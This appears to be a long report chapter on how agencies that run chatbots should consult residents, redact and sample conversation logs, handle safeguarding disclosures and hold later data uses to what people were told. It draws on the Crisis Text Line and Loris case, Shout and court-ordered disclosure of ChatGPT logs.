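Steel describes two failures from the early 2000s, both in planned trials of a drug to prevent HIV. In Cambodia, the researchers held many public meetings. A sex workers' union demanded insurance that would continue after the trial, but the American funder could not commit money for that period. The team worked on the problem privately, and people felt stonewalled by repetitive meetings. In Cameroon, the funders had based the design on extensive research with women likely to enrol. They refused to identify the women in order to protect their privacy, and outsiders suspected a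 cover-up. After rumours spread in the media, the authorities cancelled both trials.

Consultation has also improved research. Largent and colleagues describe a trial of care after a stroke in which former patients revised the handout for participants because they worried it might imply that the usual care was inferior and discourage people who were trying to recover. In another trial, some clinics gave kidney patients dialysis sessions of at least 4.25 hours, when about 3.5 was usual. The researchers stopped the trial early, mainly because patients didn't want to stay longer than others at the same clinic. In hindsight, the team thought more consultation might have led to a better design, but the trial didn't test this.

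Largent and colleagues admit that some researchers will consult the community only to make a decision look acceptable. An agency can make this harder by publishing, before the first meeting, which decisions it has already made and which are still open. If none are open, it should call the meeting an information session rather than a consultation.

### A consultation procedure for a chatbot log

CLEAR Global's *How to hold organizations accountable for their use of digital technology* (May 2026) is a handbook for people living through crises. CLEAR Global, a non-profit organisation that works on language barriers, tells residents to expect involvement when an agency studies the problem, considers solutions, tests a prototype and runs the service. The handbook acknowledges that the funding, the messaging platform and data-sharing agreements are often settled before anyone consults residents.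 Even then, it says, residents have a right to know what the agency has decided and why, to say what would harm them, to help decide what to change, and to learn what happened to their objections.

The agency should first list every group that a summary could single out by place, language, nationality or legal status. It should then invite users and non-users from each group, including people it expects to disagree with it. Officials who decide on aid should not attend. The agency should pay participants for their time and provide interpreters.

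CLEAR Global suggests separate groups for men and women, and for people who are more and less confident with technology. Speakers of a minority language may also need their own meeting. The invitation should mention digital services in general, so that nobody has to explain to her family why she is going to a meeting about violence. Group meetings may also help people understand the information. One participant in the Tanzanian study by Bukini and colleagues remembered that hearing it in a group of five had helped. However, other studies they cite found no overall benefit from explaining things in groups first.

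At the meeting, staff show an invented conversation and the summary they would write from many like it. They ask what an unfriendly official could do with the summary. Nobody has to describe her own situation. Staff then go through the log policies one at a time:

| Log policy | Open to change? | What residents might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Checking answers for mistakes | No, because wrong answers harm people | A public list of errors corrected |
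| Handing over data under a legal order | No, because the law decides | Earlier deletion |
| The messaging platform | Not until the contract ends | A warning, or another channel for dangerous subjects |
| How long the agency keeps the text | Yes, if people still have time to complain | 30 days instead of 90 |
| Who reads conversations | Yes | No reviewers from the settlement, and women for questions about violence |
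| Which subjects the agency counts by place | Yes | No separate count of questions about registration |
| Which figures go to governments and donors | Yes, and residents have a veto over figures that name them | One figure for several settlements combined |

Staff write down each objection without the speaker's name, give it a reference number and set a date for the answer. Suppose one of the women's groups asks the agency to stop breaking down its count of registration questions by settlement. Within two weeks the agency agrees or explains its refusal, aloud and in writing, in the group's language. Staff should record the objection in the register in the group's own words, because "concerns about data" would hide what the women were afraid of.

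If community members are dissatisfied with the agency's answer, they can write to its head office, its donor or the data protection authority. The agency should hand out those addresses at the first meeting. CLEAR Global advises communities to consider complaining collectively, which puts more pressure on an organisation and makes the individuals affected less visible.

Groups may also disagree with each other. The CIOMS guidelines advise researchers to move the study to another community if the disagreement is severe. An agency running a chatbot can instead switch off logging for the settlement, keep answering questions there, and use test questions to look for the chatbot's mistakes until people reach an agreement. Before the first meeting, the agency should decide who can order this, preferably someone outside the chatbot team.

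The agency should show residents the first real summary before sending it to anyone else, since they may notice a danger in actual figures that they missed in invented ones. It should also consult them again before it adds a new use, changes supplier or signs an agreement to share data. Even if the service stays the same, the agency needs to ask again at least once a year because the population changes. If 5 per cent of residents leave each month and newcomers replace them, only 54 per cent of the people who lived there at the first consultation remain after a year.

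## Reading the conversations with the least intrusion

Residents who accept that an agency must check its chatbot's answers may still want as few people as possible to read what they typed. The operator can do much to limit the number of readers by processing the log in a fixed order. It redacts the conversations first, because every later copy contains whatever the redaction missed.

| Step | What it protects | What it costs in finding faults |
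|---|---|---|
| 1. Redact the text | Names, numbers and addresses | Can remove facts on which the right answer depends |
| 2. Store identity separately | The link between the words and an account or phone | Staff can't follow one person's problem across several conversations |
| 3. Let software sort or summarise | Conversations that nobody then needs to open | Software may overlook the same mistakes as the chatbot |
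| 4. Draw a random sample | Everyone outside the sample | Rare faults may not appear |
| 5. Give the sample to trained reviewers | People in the sample, from gossip and careless copying | Fewer readers, especially in small languages |
| 6. Record who opened what | Everyone, from staff who browse | Only some staff time |

The random sample has to come from the whole log, including conversations the software rated as good. Otherwise reviewers will see only the kinds of fault the software already detects.

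### What redaction catches and misses

Suppose Selam types, "I came here eight months ago with my son. My husband drives the number 14 bus and he hits me." A pattern filter like GOV.UK Chat's would find no email address, phone number or card number in this message, but anyone who knows the drivers on that route could work out who she is.

A language model can do better because it considers the meaning of the whole message. It might replace the bus route with "has a job". *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that relies largely on patterns, found 7 per cent of the most sensitive details, such as religion, illness and criminal record. GPT-4.1 found 74 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77 per cent. Invented records tend to state a person's religion or illness plainly, so these models might miss more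 in real messages.

Some published figures are much better. Two models in *PRvL* (2025) missed only about 2 and 3 per cent of identifying details in a standard test. OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, missed 2 per cent in another test. But it warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool".

Results on other material are weaker. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same filter on 32 sets of text. In English customer-support messages, it found 84 per cent of the identifying details, but more than half of the passages it marked were wrong or had the wrong boundaries. It was good at finding emails and phone numbers but poor at finding names and addresses. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) reports that a different model, trained for redaction, reached 87.6 per cent accuracy on untidy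 real messages from the chat platform Discord.

Flagging too much text also does damage. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that filters with good test scores can still flag a lot of harmless text. If a filter deletes "eight months" from Selam's message, a reviewer can't tell whether the chatbot applied the right rule for new arrivals. Replacing it with "less than a year" may keep enough detail, but only if the benefit rules don't change at six months.

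### Weaker results in other languages

Redaction often works worst for the people a refugee service is meant to reach. Uppala tested how well OpenAI's filter recognises names in encyclopaedia-style text. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of names the filter finds with the share of its marks that are correct. The filter scored 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. It was not designed for this kind of text, which probably lowers every score but does not explain why it performs so much worse in Farsi than in English.

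Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, tested 13 combinations of language and country, including Hindi in India and Arabic in the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4o, now an old model, found 43.7 per cent of the identifying details on its own. Adding patterns for each country's identity numbers and other formats raised the share to 60.5 per cent. The researchers counted a detail as found only if the software marked its exact boundaries, so fewer details would be left completely exposed than these figures suggest.

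Filters that remove identifying details can miss more of them when the names are foreign, even in English text. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained on American hospital notes found 99 per cent of the identifying details in them. When the researchers swapped in names, addresses and numbers typical of other languages, the share fell to 77 per cent for Spanish and 75 per cent for Bengali. Training on a wider mix raised it to at least 98 per cent for all five languages tested, even when the mix left out the language under test. An operator can therefore fix much of this problem cheaply, but it has to test the filter on names like those of its own users.

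### Why reading less can protect more than filtering better

Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations and 5 per cent of them, or 5,000, identify someone. A filter that cleans 90 per cent of those leaves 500. If reviewers open a random sample of 1,000 conversations, they can expect to see about five that still identify someone.

| What reviewers open | Identifying conversations they can expect to see |
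|---|---|
| All 100,000, without a filter | 5,000 |
| All 100,000, after a 90% filter | 500 |
| All 100,000, after a 99% filter | 50 |
| A random 1,000, without a filter | 50 |
| A random 1,000, after a 90% filter | 5 |

Reading one conversation in a hundred without filtering exposes as few people to reviewers as reading every conversation after nearly perfect filtering. But a sample of 1,000 conversations can easily miss a rare fault.

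Sampling protects people only from the reviewers. The other 495 or so identifying conversations are still in the log, where a thief could find them or a court could demand them. The operator has to delete the unread conversations to prevent this.

The example is also kind to the filter. Published rates usually count single details, and a conversation may contain several. If each of the 5,000 contains three identifying details and the filter catches 90 per cent of details independently, it cleans only

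0.9³ ≈ 73%

of the conversations completely. About 1,355 would still identify someone, and the sample would contain about 14 of them.

Five per cent is a plausible starting estimate for the share of conversations that point to a particular person or a small group, though nobody has measured this for a benefits chatbot. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found that 53 of them, or 4 per cent, did so. Scientists who describe their projects are easier to find online than most benefit claimants.

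Removing names may do little to protect people whose stories are distinctive. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people with public web pages. They then masked names and similar details in 143 interviews that AI models had traced to the right person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of these.

Wen and Li warn against applying their figures to the general population, and a stranger with a search engine would probably learn little about Selam. A reader who already knows her family poses a greater risk. Either way, an operator should not publish or share redacted conversations as if they were anonymous.

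### Summaries of many conversations

Software can also summarise conversations in bulk, so that staff see no individual messages. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, does this for conversations with its assistant Claude. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main stages:

1. A small model notes what each user wanted, leaving out identifying details.
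2. Software groups similar notes and drops groups below a minimum size, such as 50 conversations.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model checks the summaries for private details.

These layers reduce the risk but do not remove it. Annamalai and colleagues tested their own copy of the system with invented medical chats and found that an outsider who tampers with the input could learn a person's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that outside testers had failed to re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not cover attackers who tamper with the input.

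A careless summary can expose personal details even when nobody attacks the system. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake contact details and unusual phrases in 3,000 invented conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. None appeared when the system published only groups of at least 25 conversations and redacted the summaries. But this was an easy test because the redaction included patterns written for the planted text, and those patterns would not catch a case like the bus driver's.

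The minimum size also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. In a real service, the missing groups could include speakers of less common languages, whose problems staff are already likely to overlook.

*Urania* (2025) describes a system with a stronger safeguard, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. This would protect Selam but would not have protected the refugee settlement described earlier, where a figure about 400 people caused the harm.

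A summary might show staff that many people ask how separation affects their payments, but not whether the chatbot answered correctly. Summaries are therefore most useful for choosing subjects for test questions, and somebody still has to read a sample of the answers.

### The claim that re-identification was impossible

HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, runs two WhatsApp chatbots, MamaBot AI for pregnancy and child health and Vax-AI for vaccination. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) used the chatbots' logs, together with web pages and doctors' guides, to train two language models. They deleted the columns for user ID, phone number, name and location and kept the questions and answers. They write that "no re-identification was possible" after that.

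Deleting columns cannot support such a strong claim, because people also put identifying facts in their messages. The team says it cleaned the text by removing duplicates and standardising the format, which would leave intact a question from a woman who mentions that she is the only midwife in her village and is expecting twins. Most questions about vaccines probably identify nobody, and there is no sign that anyone has traced a user. But the team could safely have claimed only that it had removed the direct identifiers stored beside the messages. To claim more, it would have needed to search the messages for identifying facts and then test whether someone with local knowledge could recognise the writers.

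The claim matters because the team's permission depends on it. HelpMum's terms of service allow it to use anonymised conversations for research and to improve the service. If some messages still identify their writers, the terms don't clearly cover them.

Ajibade and colleagues took more care with the two doctors who rated the models' answers than with the people whose questions helped to train the models. The lead researcher explained the study to the doctors and told them they could withdraw, and both agreed verbally, even though they co-wrote the paper. For the people who asked the questions, the paper cites only the terms of service.

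Participants in Anthropic's interviews consented to the release of their transcripts, but *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) points out that the AI interviewer had assured those in the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. An operator can't promise that about free text, but it can tell people that it removes names and numbers and that a reader might still guess who they are.

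### Letting people edit what they wrote

An operator could let users edit a conversation before anyone reads it, since they know better than any filter which details would identify them. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, tested this with 188 people in the United States. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, a subject on which people may have something to hide. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely. A second could edit it with software that highlighted identifying details and offered to replace each with a label or a vaguer phrase. A third could not edit it.

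The highlighting cut identifying details by 41.2 per cent, with no significant loss in answer quality. Free editing increased identifying details by 2.6 per cent, because some people used it to explain themselves more fully. People in all three groups reported similar feelings of control, so an operator can't rely on those feelings to judge whether an editing tool works.

The tool was least effective for participants who had disclosed the most. The quarter who had disclosed least began with an average of 3.5 identifying details and removed 62 per cent of them. The quarter who had disclosed most began with an average of 13.3 and removed 36 per cent, which would leave roughly eight or nine each.

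These were paid volunteers who were fluent in English and had time to go through a transcript. Selam has a borrowed phone and may want to close the chat quickly. An operator could offer her one button that accepts every suggested change, and keep nothing if she leaves without pressing it. The software would still have to flag the bus route as a problem.

### Reviewers, contractors and people who were never asked

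Reviewers should work on the operator's own system, with no way to download conversations or search them by name. The access record should show who opened which conversation, when, and for what task. Someone outside the review team can compare this record with the assigned sample and ask why any other conversations were opened. The same controls have to cover copies in analysis tools, where one query can return thousands of conversations.

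Contractors are harder to supervise. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) raises the concern that it is often unclear how companies that supply AI to governments store and process people's data. GDS gives its AI supplier no access to the log, but a smaller operator may need contractors to find the chatbot's faults in languages that none of its staff know. Its contract should name the reviewers, require them to work on the operator's system and forbid any other use of what they read.

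For a small language, the best reviewer is often someone from the user's community, who understands the idioms but may also recognise the writer. Suppose 3,000 people in Selam's city speak her language and a reviewer knows 150 of them. If he reads 200 conversations from that city, each from a different person picked at random, about ten will come from people he knows. The operator can instead send the conversations to a reviewer in another country. Machine translation would let an outsider read them, but it could hide the misunderstanding that led to a wrong answer. Any reviewer who recognises someone should be able to close the conversation and pass it on without giving a reason.

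Selam's message also contains a serious accusation against her husband. She can't consent for him, and asking him would put her in danger. The operator should redact details about other people, including her son, as carefully as her own, and reviewers should not record her accusation as fact.

He might also ask the operator for all the data it holds about him. European law lets an operator withhold data if releasing it would harm someone else's rights, and that exception would clearly apply here. It is safer still if nobody can find the conversation by searching for his name.

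### What to do when a conversation reveals danger

A reviewer may open Selam's conversation three weeks after she wrote it, so the chatbot itself should immediately show an emergency number and helplines, including one that accepts text messages for people who cannot speak aloud. The Government Digital Service's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat covers wrong answers and attempts to trick the chatbot. It includes no procedure for messages about suicide, abuse or threats, though the service may have one internally.

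Reviewers also need to know whom to tell, so the operator should appoint a safeguarding lead who is trained to respond to such messages and has no part in deciding benefits or asylum claims. The times below are a starting point for discussion with local emergency and child protection services.

| What the reviewer reads | When the lead must hear of it | What the lead does |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for suicide or killing that could still happen | Within 15 minutes, by phone | Decides within an hour whether to identify the person and call for help |
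| A child who may be at risk of abuse | Within an hour | Decides the same day, following local child protection law |
| Violence against an adult, with no immediate threat to life | The same working day | Checks what help the chatbot offered, and makes no contact unless she asked for it |
| A danger that has clearly passed, or a vague remark | In a weekly report | Has the chatbot's reply corrected if it was poor |

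Only the lead and one other person, acting together, should be able to link a conversation to an account. They should record their reason each time, including when they decide to do nothing. Contacting the person can be dangerous. A call about Selam's message would reach her sister-in-law's phone, and her husband might be home if the police visited.

The operator needs to warn people before they type:

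> Nobody watches this chat as you write. If you are in danger now, call 112. A worker may read this later. If they think someone could die or a child is not safe, they may try to find out who you are and get help.

That takes about 21 seconds to read aloud at the same slow pace as the consent script.

The case is harder when the operator told people only that staff read conversations to check the answers. The argument for intervening is that somebody may die. Selam agreed to quality checks, but it is hard to believe she meant for a reviewer to read about a planned killing, score the chatbot's reply and move on. Saving a life is also a separate legal basis, so the operator would not need her consent.

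The argument against identifying her is that she shared her story on other terms. Staff would break the separation between her words and her account, and they might identify the wrong woman from the account. She may have asked a machine because she did not want anyone to act yet. If people hear that a question to the benefits chatbot can lead to a visit from officials, they may stop asking. Mehta lists domestic violence, mental health crises and immigration among the subjects people may avoid if they fear exposure.

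Review would also find very few of the people in danger. If 50 of the 100,000 conversations involved an immediate threat to life, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of them. Software could scan every conversation, but if it recognised 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would produce 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff would have to open every flagged conversation, and an operator that does this is running a monitoring service and has to tell people so.

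If users were told only that staff read conversations for quality control, staff should still act when a life seems to be in immediate danger or when the law requires them to report a risk to a child. For other violence against an adult, they should leave the decision to the victim and make sure the chatbot tells the next person where to find help. After the first intervention, the operator has to change its notice, because it can no longer truthfully say that staff read conversations only to check the answers.

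## Holding later uses to what people were told

An operator can change its notice quickly, but the conversations already in its log came from people who saw the old one. Two crisis helplines have had to justify what they did with such conversations. The messages they receive are at least as sensitive as Selam's, and the helplines had good reasons to learn from them.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

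Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, has offered free support by text message since 2013. Someone in distress texts a number and receives an automatic message before a trained volunteer replies. The message links to the terms of service and privacy policy, "to which all texters consent", according to the organisation's statement quoted in the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

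By January 2018, the helpline's volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people, according to *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019). Academics wanted to study the conversations, and in 2016 the helpline began a pilot that gave approved researchers access to them without names and similar details. The helpline promised on its website "no commercial use. Never ever ever." That promise had disappeared by late July 2017, according to *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* by Reierson (2024), a former volunteer who campaigns for reform of the helpline. In November a for-profit company called Loris.ai was founded with the same chief executive as the helpline, and in January 2018 it received a licence to use the anonymised conversations. Loris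 made software to help customer service staff judge a customer's mood and choose a reply.

On 28 January 2022, Politico reported that the helpline Crisis Text Line was sharing data with Loris. The helpline first complained that the story had "cherry-picked and omitted information", according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. Three days later, it ended the sharing. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data and had put a plain summary at the top of its terms.

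The organisation's defence is that it had removed identifying details, that its relationship with Loris was public, and that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020. Trujillo (2025), its chief executive, adds in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the helpline hoped to reduce stress in other settings and perhaps earn income for its own work. It never sold personally identifiable information, and in the end it made no money from Loris.

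Removing names reduced the danger to texters, and nobody seems to have shown that Loris identified anyone. The other points are weaker. Loris advertised its origins to business customers, but a person in crisis does not read a customer service company's website. And failing to make money doesn't change what the organisation licensed the conversations for.

### Why training counsellors seemed different

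The most candid account is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) by danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding member of the helpline's board. It describes a series of decisions about how to use texters' conversations, each a little further removed from the texter's request for help.

The helpline had to store messages so that one counsellor could take over from another, and supervisors read them to give feedback. The board then considered using the messages to train new counsellors, which would help other people but not the person who wrote them. One board member decided that this was ethical without explicit consent, and that it would be unethical not to, because better training helps the next person in crisis. She reasoned similarly about software that moves those at greatest physical risk to the front of the queue, although she worried that it could be biased.

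Academic research troubled her more. She had generally opposed research on people's private data without their consent, and she knew nobody in crisis would read the terms. She accepted such research as long as the helpline chose projects likely to help texters, counsellors or other services.

The helpline protected the conversations it shared with Loris in much the same way as those it shared with researchers, by controlling access and removing identifying details. The board had refused to sell data to insurers and others. Some directors hoped the helpline's shares in Loris would bring in money. boyd hoped that if more people learned the counsellors' skills, fewer would need a helpline. She writes that she would not vote for the arrangement again, though she doesn't base this on a single principle.

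The two uses differ partly in how directly they benefit people like the texter. A counsellor trained on old conversations answers the next person who texts. Loris could help texters only if its software sold and the profits reached the helpline, or if better customer service made people less distressed. Almost any commercial use could be defended by reasoning this indirect. The helpline had also promised no commercial use, and it would have broken that promise even with better redaction.

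WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* suggests a test, which is whether people would keep texting the helpline if it told them it would use their conversation to help its for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. An operator can write a similar notice for every use it plans and ask whether people would continue after reading it. The test is imperfect, because a notice about court orders would also put people off, and the operator has to tell them about those anyway. But an operator should not go ahead with an optional use that it would be embarrassed to announce in the chat.

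### Whether terms of service can count as research consent

The 2019 article by Pisani and colleagues presented the research pilot as a model for other organisations. It recommended telling users "in an unobtrusive way" that researchers may receive anonymised data. The helpline did this through the link to its terms. The other safeguards were much stronger. Researchers needed approval from their university's ethics board, worked on a remote system from which they could not copy data, and could not pursue projects aimed at profit. The helpline accepted 20 of more than 100 applications.

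The article led to a dispute in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Reierson argued in December 2024 that consent to research requires more than agreeing to terms of service, especially for people in crisis, some of them children. The terms also gave the organisation broad control over the data for any purpose. He also disputed that the volunteers, who had written half of each conversation, had consented. Trujillo replied that they had accepted the general privacy policy.

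In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) agree that the terms were a limited way to inform people, but defend the pilot because ethics boards reviewed each project. Such boards often decide that a study of existing data without identifying details is not research on human subjects, so the usual consent rules don't apply. They add that nobody on the data advisory board had a role in Loris or knew about it.

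The journal's editor, Eysenbach (2025), takes a middle position in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*. He writes that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent, but that ethics boards can waive consent and the article never offered the link as a sufficient safeguard. He thinks the helpline's "cardinal mistake" may have been to promise that companies would never get the data and then reverse that policy, assuming that people who accept academic research would also accept sharing data with companies.

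Hardly anyone in this exchange defends the link as informed consent by itself. boyd puts it most bluntly: "A ToS is not consent." The justification for the research pilot therefore rests on the ethics boards and technical controls, which is respectable if the organisation says openly that it is relying on them. A person in distress will probably miss a notice described as "unobtrusive". Loris is harder to defend because texters did not meaningfully consent to it and the committee that vetted the academics apparently did not review it.

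That committee was also less independent than it looked, because the helpline's chief data scientist chaired it. The journal's *Correction* (2024) lists ties between the article's authors and the helpline that they had not declared as conflicts of interest, including unpaid places on its advisory boards. The authors had thought they did not need to declare these ties. The editors disagreed but found no intent to deceive. An operator that sets up a similar committee for chatbot logs should have it review every outside use, including commercial ones, and appoint a chair from outside the organisation.

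### Shout's promise

Shout, a British helpline run by the charity Mental Health Innovations, uses Crisis Text Line's software. Both organisations told the BBC that no British data went to Loris. But in February 2022 the *Observer* reported that Shout had let researchers at Imperial College London study anonymised conversations, after once promising on its website that individual conversations would never be shared.

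Shout (2022) replied within days in a statement on its website. It said that it removed names, workplaces, phone numbers and similar details before sharing anything, and that "as such, researchers cannot access complete conversations". It seems to have used "complete" to mean conversations that still contained those details, but many readers would take the statement to mean that researchers saw only extracts.

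Britain's data protection regulator investigated the allegations. It finished in March 2023 and found them "entirely unfounded", according to Mental Health Innovations' *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2022). This is the charity's own summary, in a passage explaining why its fundraising had suffered, and it omits the regulator's reasons. Even if the sharing was lawful, it may still have broken the promise.

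Shout had a better case than Crisis Text Line, because more than a third of its conversations involve suicidal thoughts and research on suicide prevention could help people like its texters. But even one careless sentence on a website can be a reason to hold back such research, because the promise it made might be why somebody wrote at all. The researchers could also have waited without losing much. Shout held 549,061 conversations from 2018 to 2020 and 663,719 in 2022 alone, so if it had changed its notice at the end of 2021 and used only later conversations, it would have had a larger collection than the 2018 to 2020 one within a year.

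Shout handled a later change more carefully. It relied solely on consent as its legal basis until 6 November 2023, when it moved to legitimate interests. In its current privacy notice, Shout (2026) explains that the new basis covers use of the service after that date, while consent still governs data from people who had given it.

### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Researchers who store data for studies they can't yet describe have developed three ways of asking:

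- Broad consent. A person agrees once to a range of future uses within stated limits, such as research on how newcomers find out about benefits, with a committee approving each study. Agreeing to "any purpose" has no such limits, so it is blanket consent.
- Tiered consent. The person chooses among uses, and might accept university research but refuse commercial use.
- Dynamic consent. The operator comes back with each new use, usually through an app or website, and the person can change earlier choices.

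Dynamic consent gives people the most control, but the operator has to be able to reach them. A message asking Selam about a new study would go to her sister-in-law's phone. The helpline run by CALM, a British suicide prevention charity, has the same difficulty because it does not record callers' numbers. In its *Helpline privacy policy*, CALM says it cannot notify people directly of changes and treats further use of the service as acceptance. That might cover a caller's later conversations if she has seen the change, but it can't cover conversations she has already had.

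Tiered consent is practical only with very few choices. Four yes-or-no questions produce 16 combinations, and the operator has to respect each one in every copy of the log. For a benefits chatbot, one question about checking the chatbot's answers and one about outside research are probably enough. The research question should come after the chatbot has answered.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives a firmer legal basis to broad consent, in which a person agrees to an area of scientific research whose purposes cannot be fully identified when consent is requested. The request must meet the recognised ethical standards of that field. Where the purposes of the research allow, people must be able to consent to only part of it. Key parts of the Act were taking effect by the spring of 2026, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026).

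The Act counts commercial research as scientific if it can reasonably be described that way. Product development alone would fit that description poorly, though a company might try to describe work on customer service software like Loris's as research. The provision relaxes only the rule that consent must be specific. Consent must still be freely given, so an operator can't rely on the provision if Selam was afraid to refuse.

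### A rule for each change of purpose

Operators need a rule for later uses of conversations before someone proposes a worthwhile use that would break it. The rule below is stricter than the law in places because it is based on what people saw on the screen rather than on what the terms could be read to allow.

| Decision | When it applies | Example | Conversations already in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
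| Covered already | The operator described this use in plain words before people typed | Staff check last week's answers about rent | Staff can use them |
| New notice | The aim is the same, but a detail changes that people might care about | A contractor starts reading conversations in Farsi | Leave them out unless people can hear of the change and object |
| New consent | The aim or the recipient is new, or nobody can undo the use | A university studies the conversations, or a supplier trains a model on them | Use only those whose writers agree |
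| Forbidden | The operator promised not to do it, or someone could use the conversation against its writer | The benefits office searches for undeclared partners | Never use them |

The operator should start at the bottom of the table and work up, because a use that looks like service improvement may also break a promise. If two rows seem to fit, the stricter one applies. Broad wording doesn't make a use "covered already", as the dispute over the Havasupai blood samples showed. If staff disagree about what people would have understood, they can ask a few dozen users what they expected.

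An operator may withdraw a promise for future conversations, but not for those it collected while the promise was in force. It may not withdraw the protection against using a conversation to harm the person who wrote it, even for future conversations, because a new notice would warn people of the danger without removing it.

Under the 2025 Act, a British operator that collected data with consent generally has to ask again before using it for a new purpose, with exceptions for matters such as crime, where it can't reasonably be expected to ask. An operator that relied on public task as its legal basis has more freedom to reuse data for research, so people who were never asked depend more on a rule that holds later uses to what they were told.

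### Disclosure that no consent form can prevent

Courts can impose some later uses on an operator. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement, and the newspaper and other publishers argued that the conversations might contain evidence. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. The order applied to free accounts and most paid ones, but not to business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their conversations.

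OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep much of what it had already saved. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users had no part in the lawsuit. A benefits chatbot's log could likewise become evidence in a dispute with a software supplier, and Selam's conversation would then be kept past its deletion date for reasons unrelated to her.

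Police and immigration officials often begin with a request rather than a court order. British data protection law lets an organisation answer a police request about a crime but does not require it to. In the United States, immigration officials can issue some subpoenas without a judge, but only a court can enforce them. An operator can therefore refuse many requests, and should decide in advance who has the authority to refuse.

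Shout may disclose personal information in response to a court order, a government request or a police investigation, or to protect its own "interests, rights, safety, or property". This wording is broad enough that a reader could not tell which requests Shout would resist. Shout also contacts emergency services when a life is at risk. By June 2023 it had done so in more than 28,000 of about two million conversations, or roughly one in 70, according to Mental Health Innovations.

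A request for data held by a public service may come from another part of its own government. In 2025 American health officials gave immigration authorities data about people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Those people had given their details to get medical care, and several states sued. The operator of a government chatbot may not be able to refuse a minister's instruction to share data, so the law needs to limit sharing, or the operator needs to keep very little data.

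Chatbot conversations can also be released under public-records law. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The same year, reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city officials. In both cases, the officials had used ChatGPT for their work. It is not clear whether anyone has obtained residents' conversations with a government chatbot.

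Someone may well request a chatbot's logs under freedom of information law, perhaps for good reasons, since the New York auditors showed how badly a city can misjudge its chatbot. Britain's Freedom of Information Act generally protects other people's personal data from release, and privacy exemptions in American laws vary by state. An authority should publish its error rates and test questions but withhold residents' transcripts, since redaction does not make them anonymous. It should also check how long records law requires it to keep the log before promising early deletion.

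### Putting it truthfully

A notice that describes the log as "confidential" or promises that "we never share your data" will probably turn out to be false. The consent script for the benefits chatbot already contains a short warning about police and fraud investigators, and it should mention immigration officials if they could get the log. A button marked "Who else could see this?" could play a fuller version:

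> We plan to delete this chat after 30 days. A court can make us keep it longer or hand it over, even in a case that is not about you. The police, fraud investigators and immigration officials can ask for it. We say no unless the law forces us or someone is in serious danger. You can leave out names and addresses.

This takes about 29 seconds to read aloud. The fourth sentence is a promise, so the operator may use it only if a named person checks every request and has the power to refuse. Few people could tell from the shorter phrase "where required by law" who might read their words.

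The operator should not promise to tell people when someone requests their conversations. It may have no way to reach them, the law may forbid it, and a message on a shared phone could put them in danger. The operator can instead publish how many requests it received each year and how many it refused. If a court suspends deletion, the operator should change the notice the same day, since it is no longer true that conversations are deleted after 30 days.

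### What withdrawal can undo

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent stops later uses but does not make earlier ones unlawful. How much of the conversation the operator can still remove depends on where it has already been copied or sent.

| Where the conversation went | What the operator can do after a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The log and analysis tools | Delete the text at once |
| A contractor's system | Order deletion and ask for confirmation |
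| Backups | Let them expire, and delete the text again if staff ever restore one |
| A reviewer's score | Keep it if it quotes nothing and has no link to the conversation |
| A test question based on it | Keep it if staff changed the personal details |
| Published totals | Nothing, though one conversation rarely changes them |
| A dataset given to researchers | Ask for deletion if anyone can still find the conversation |
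| A trained model | Retrain without it, or stop using the model |

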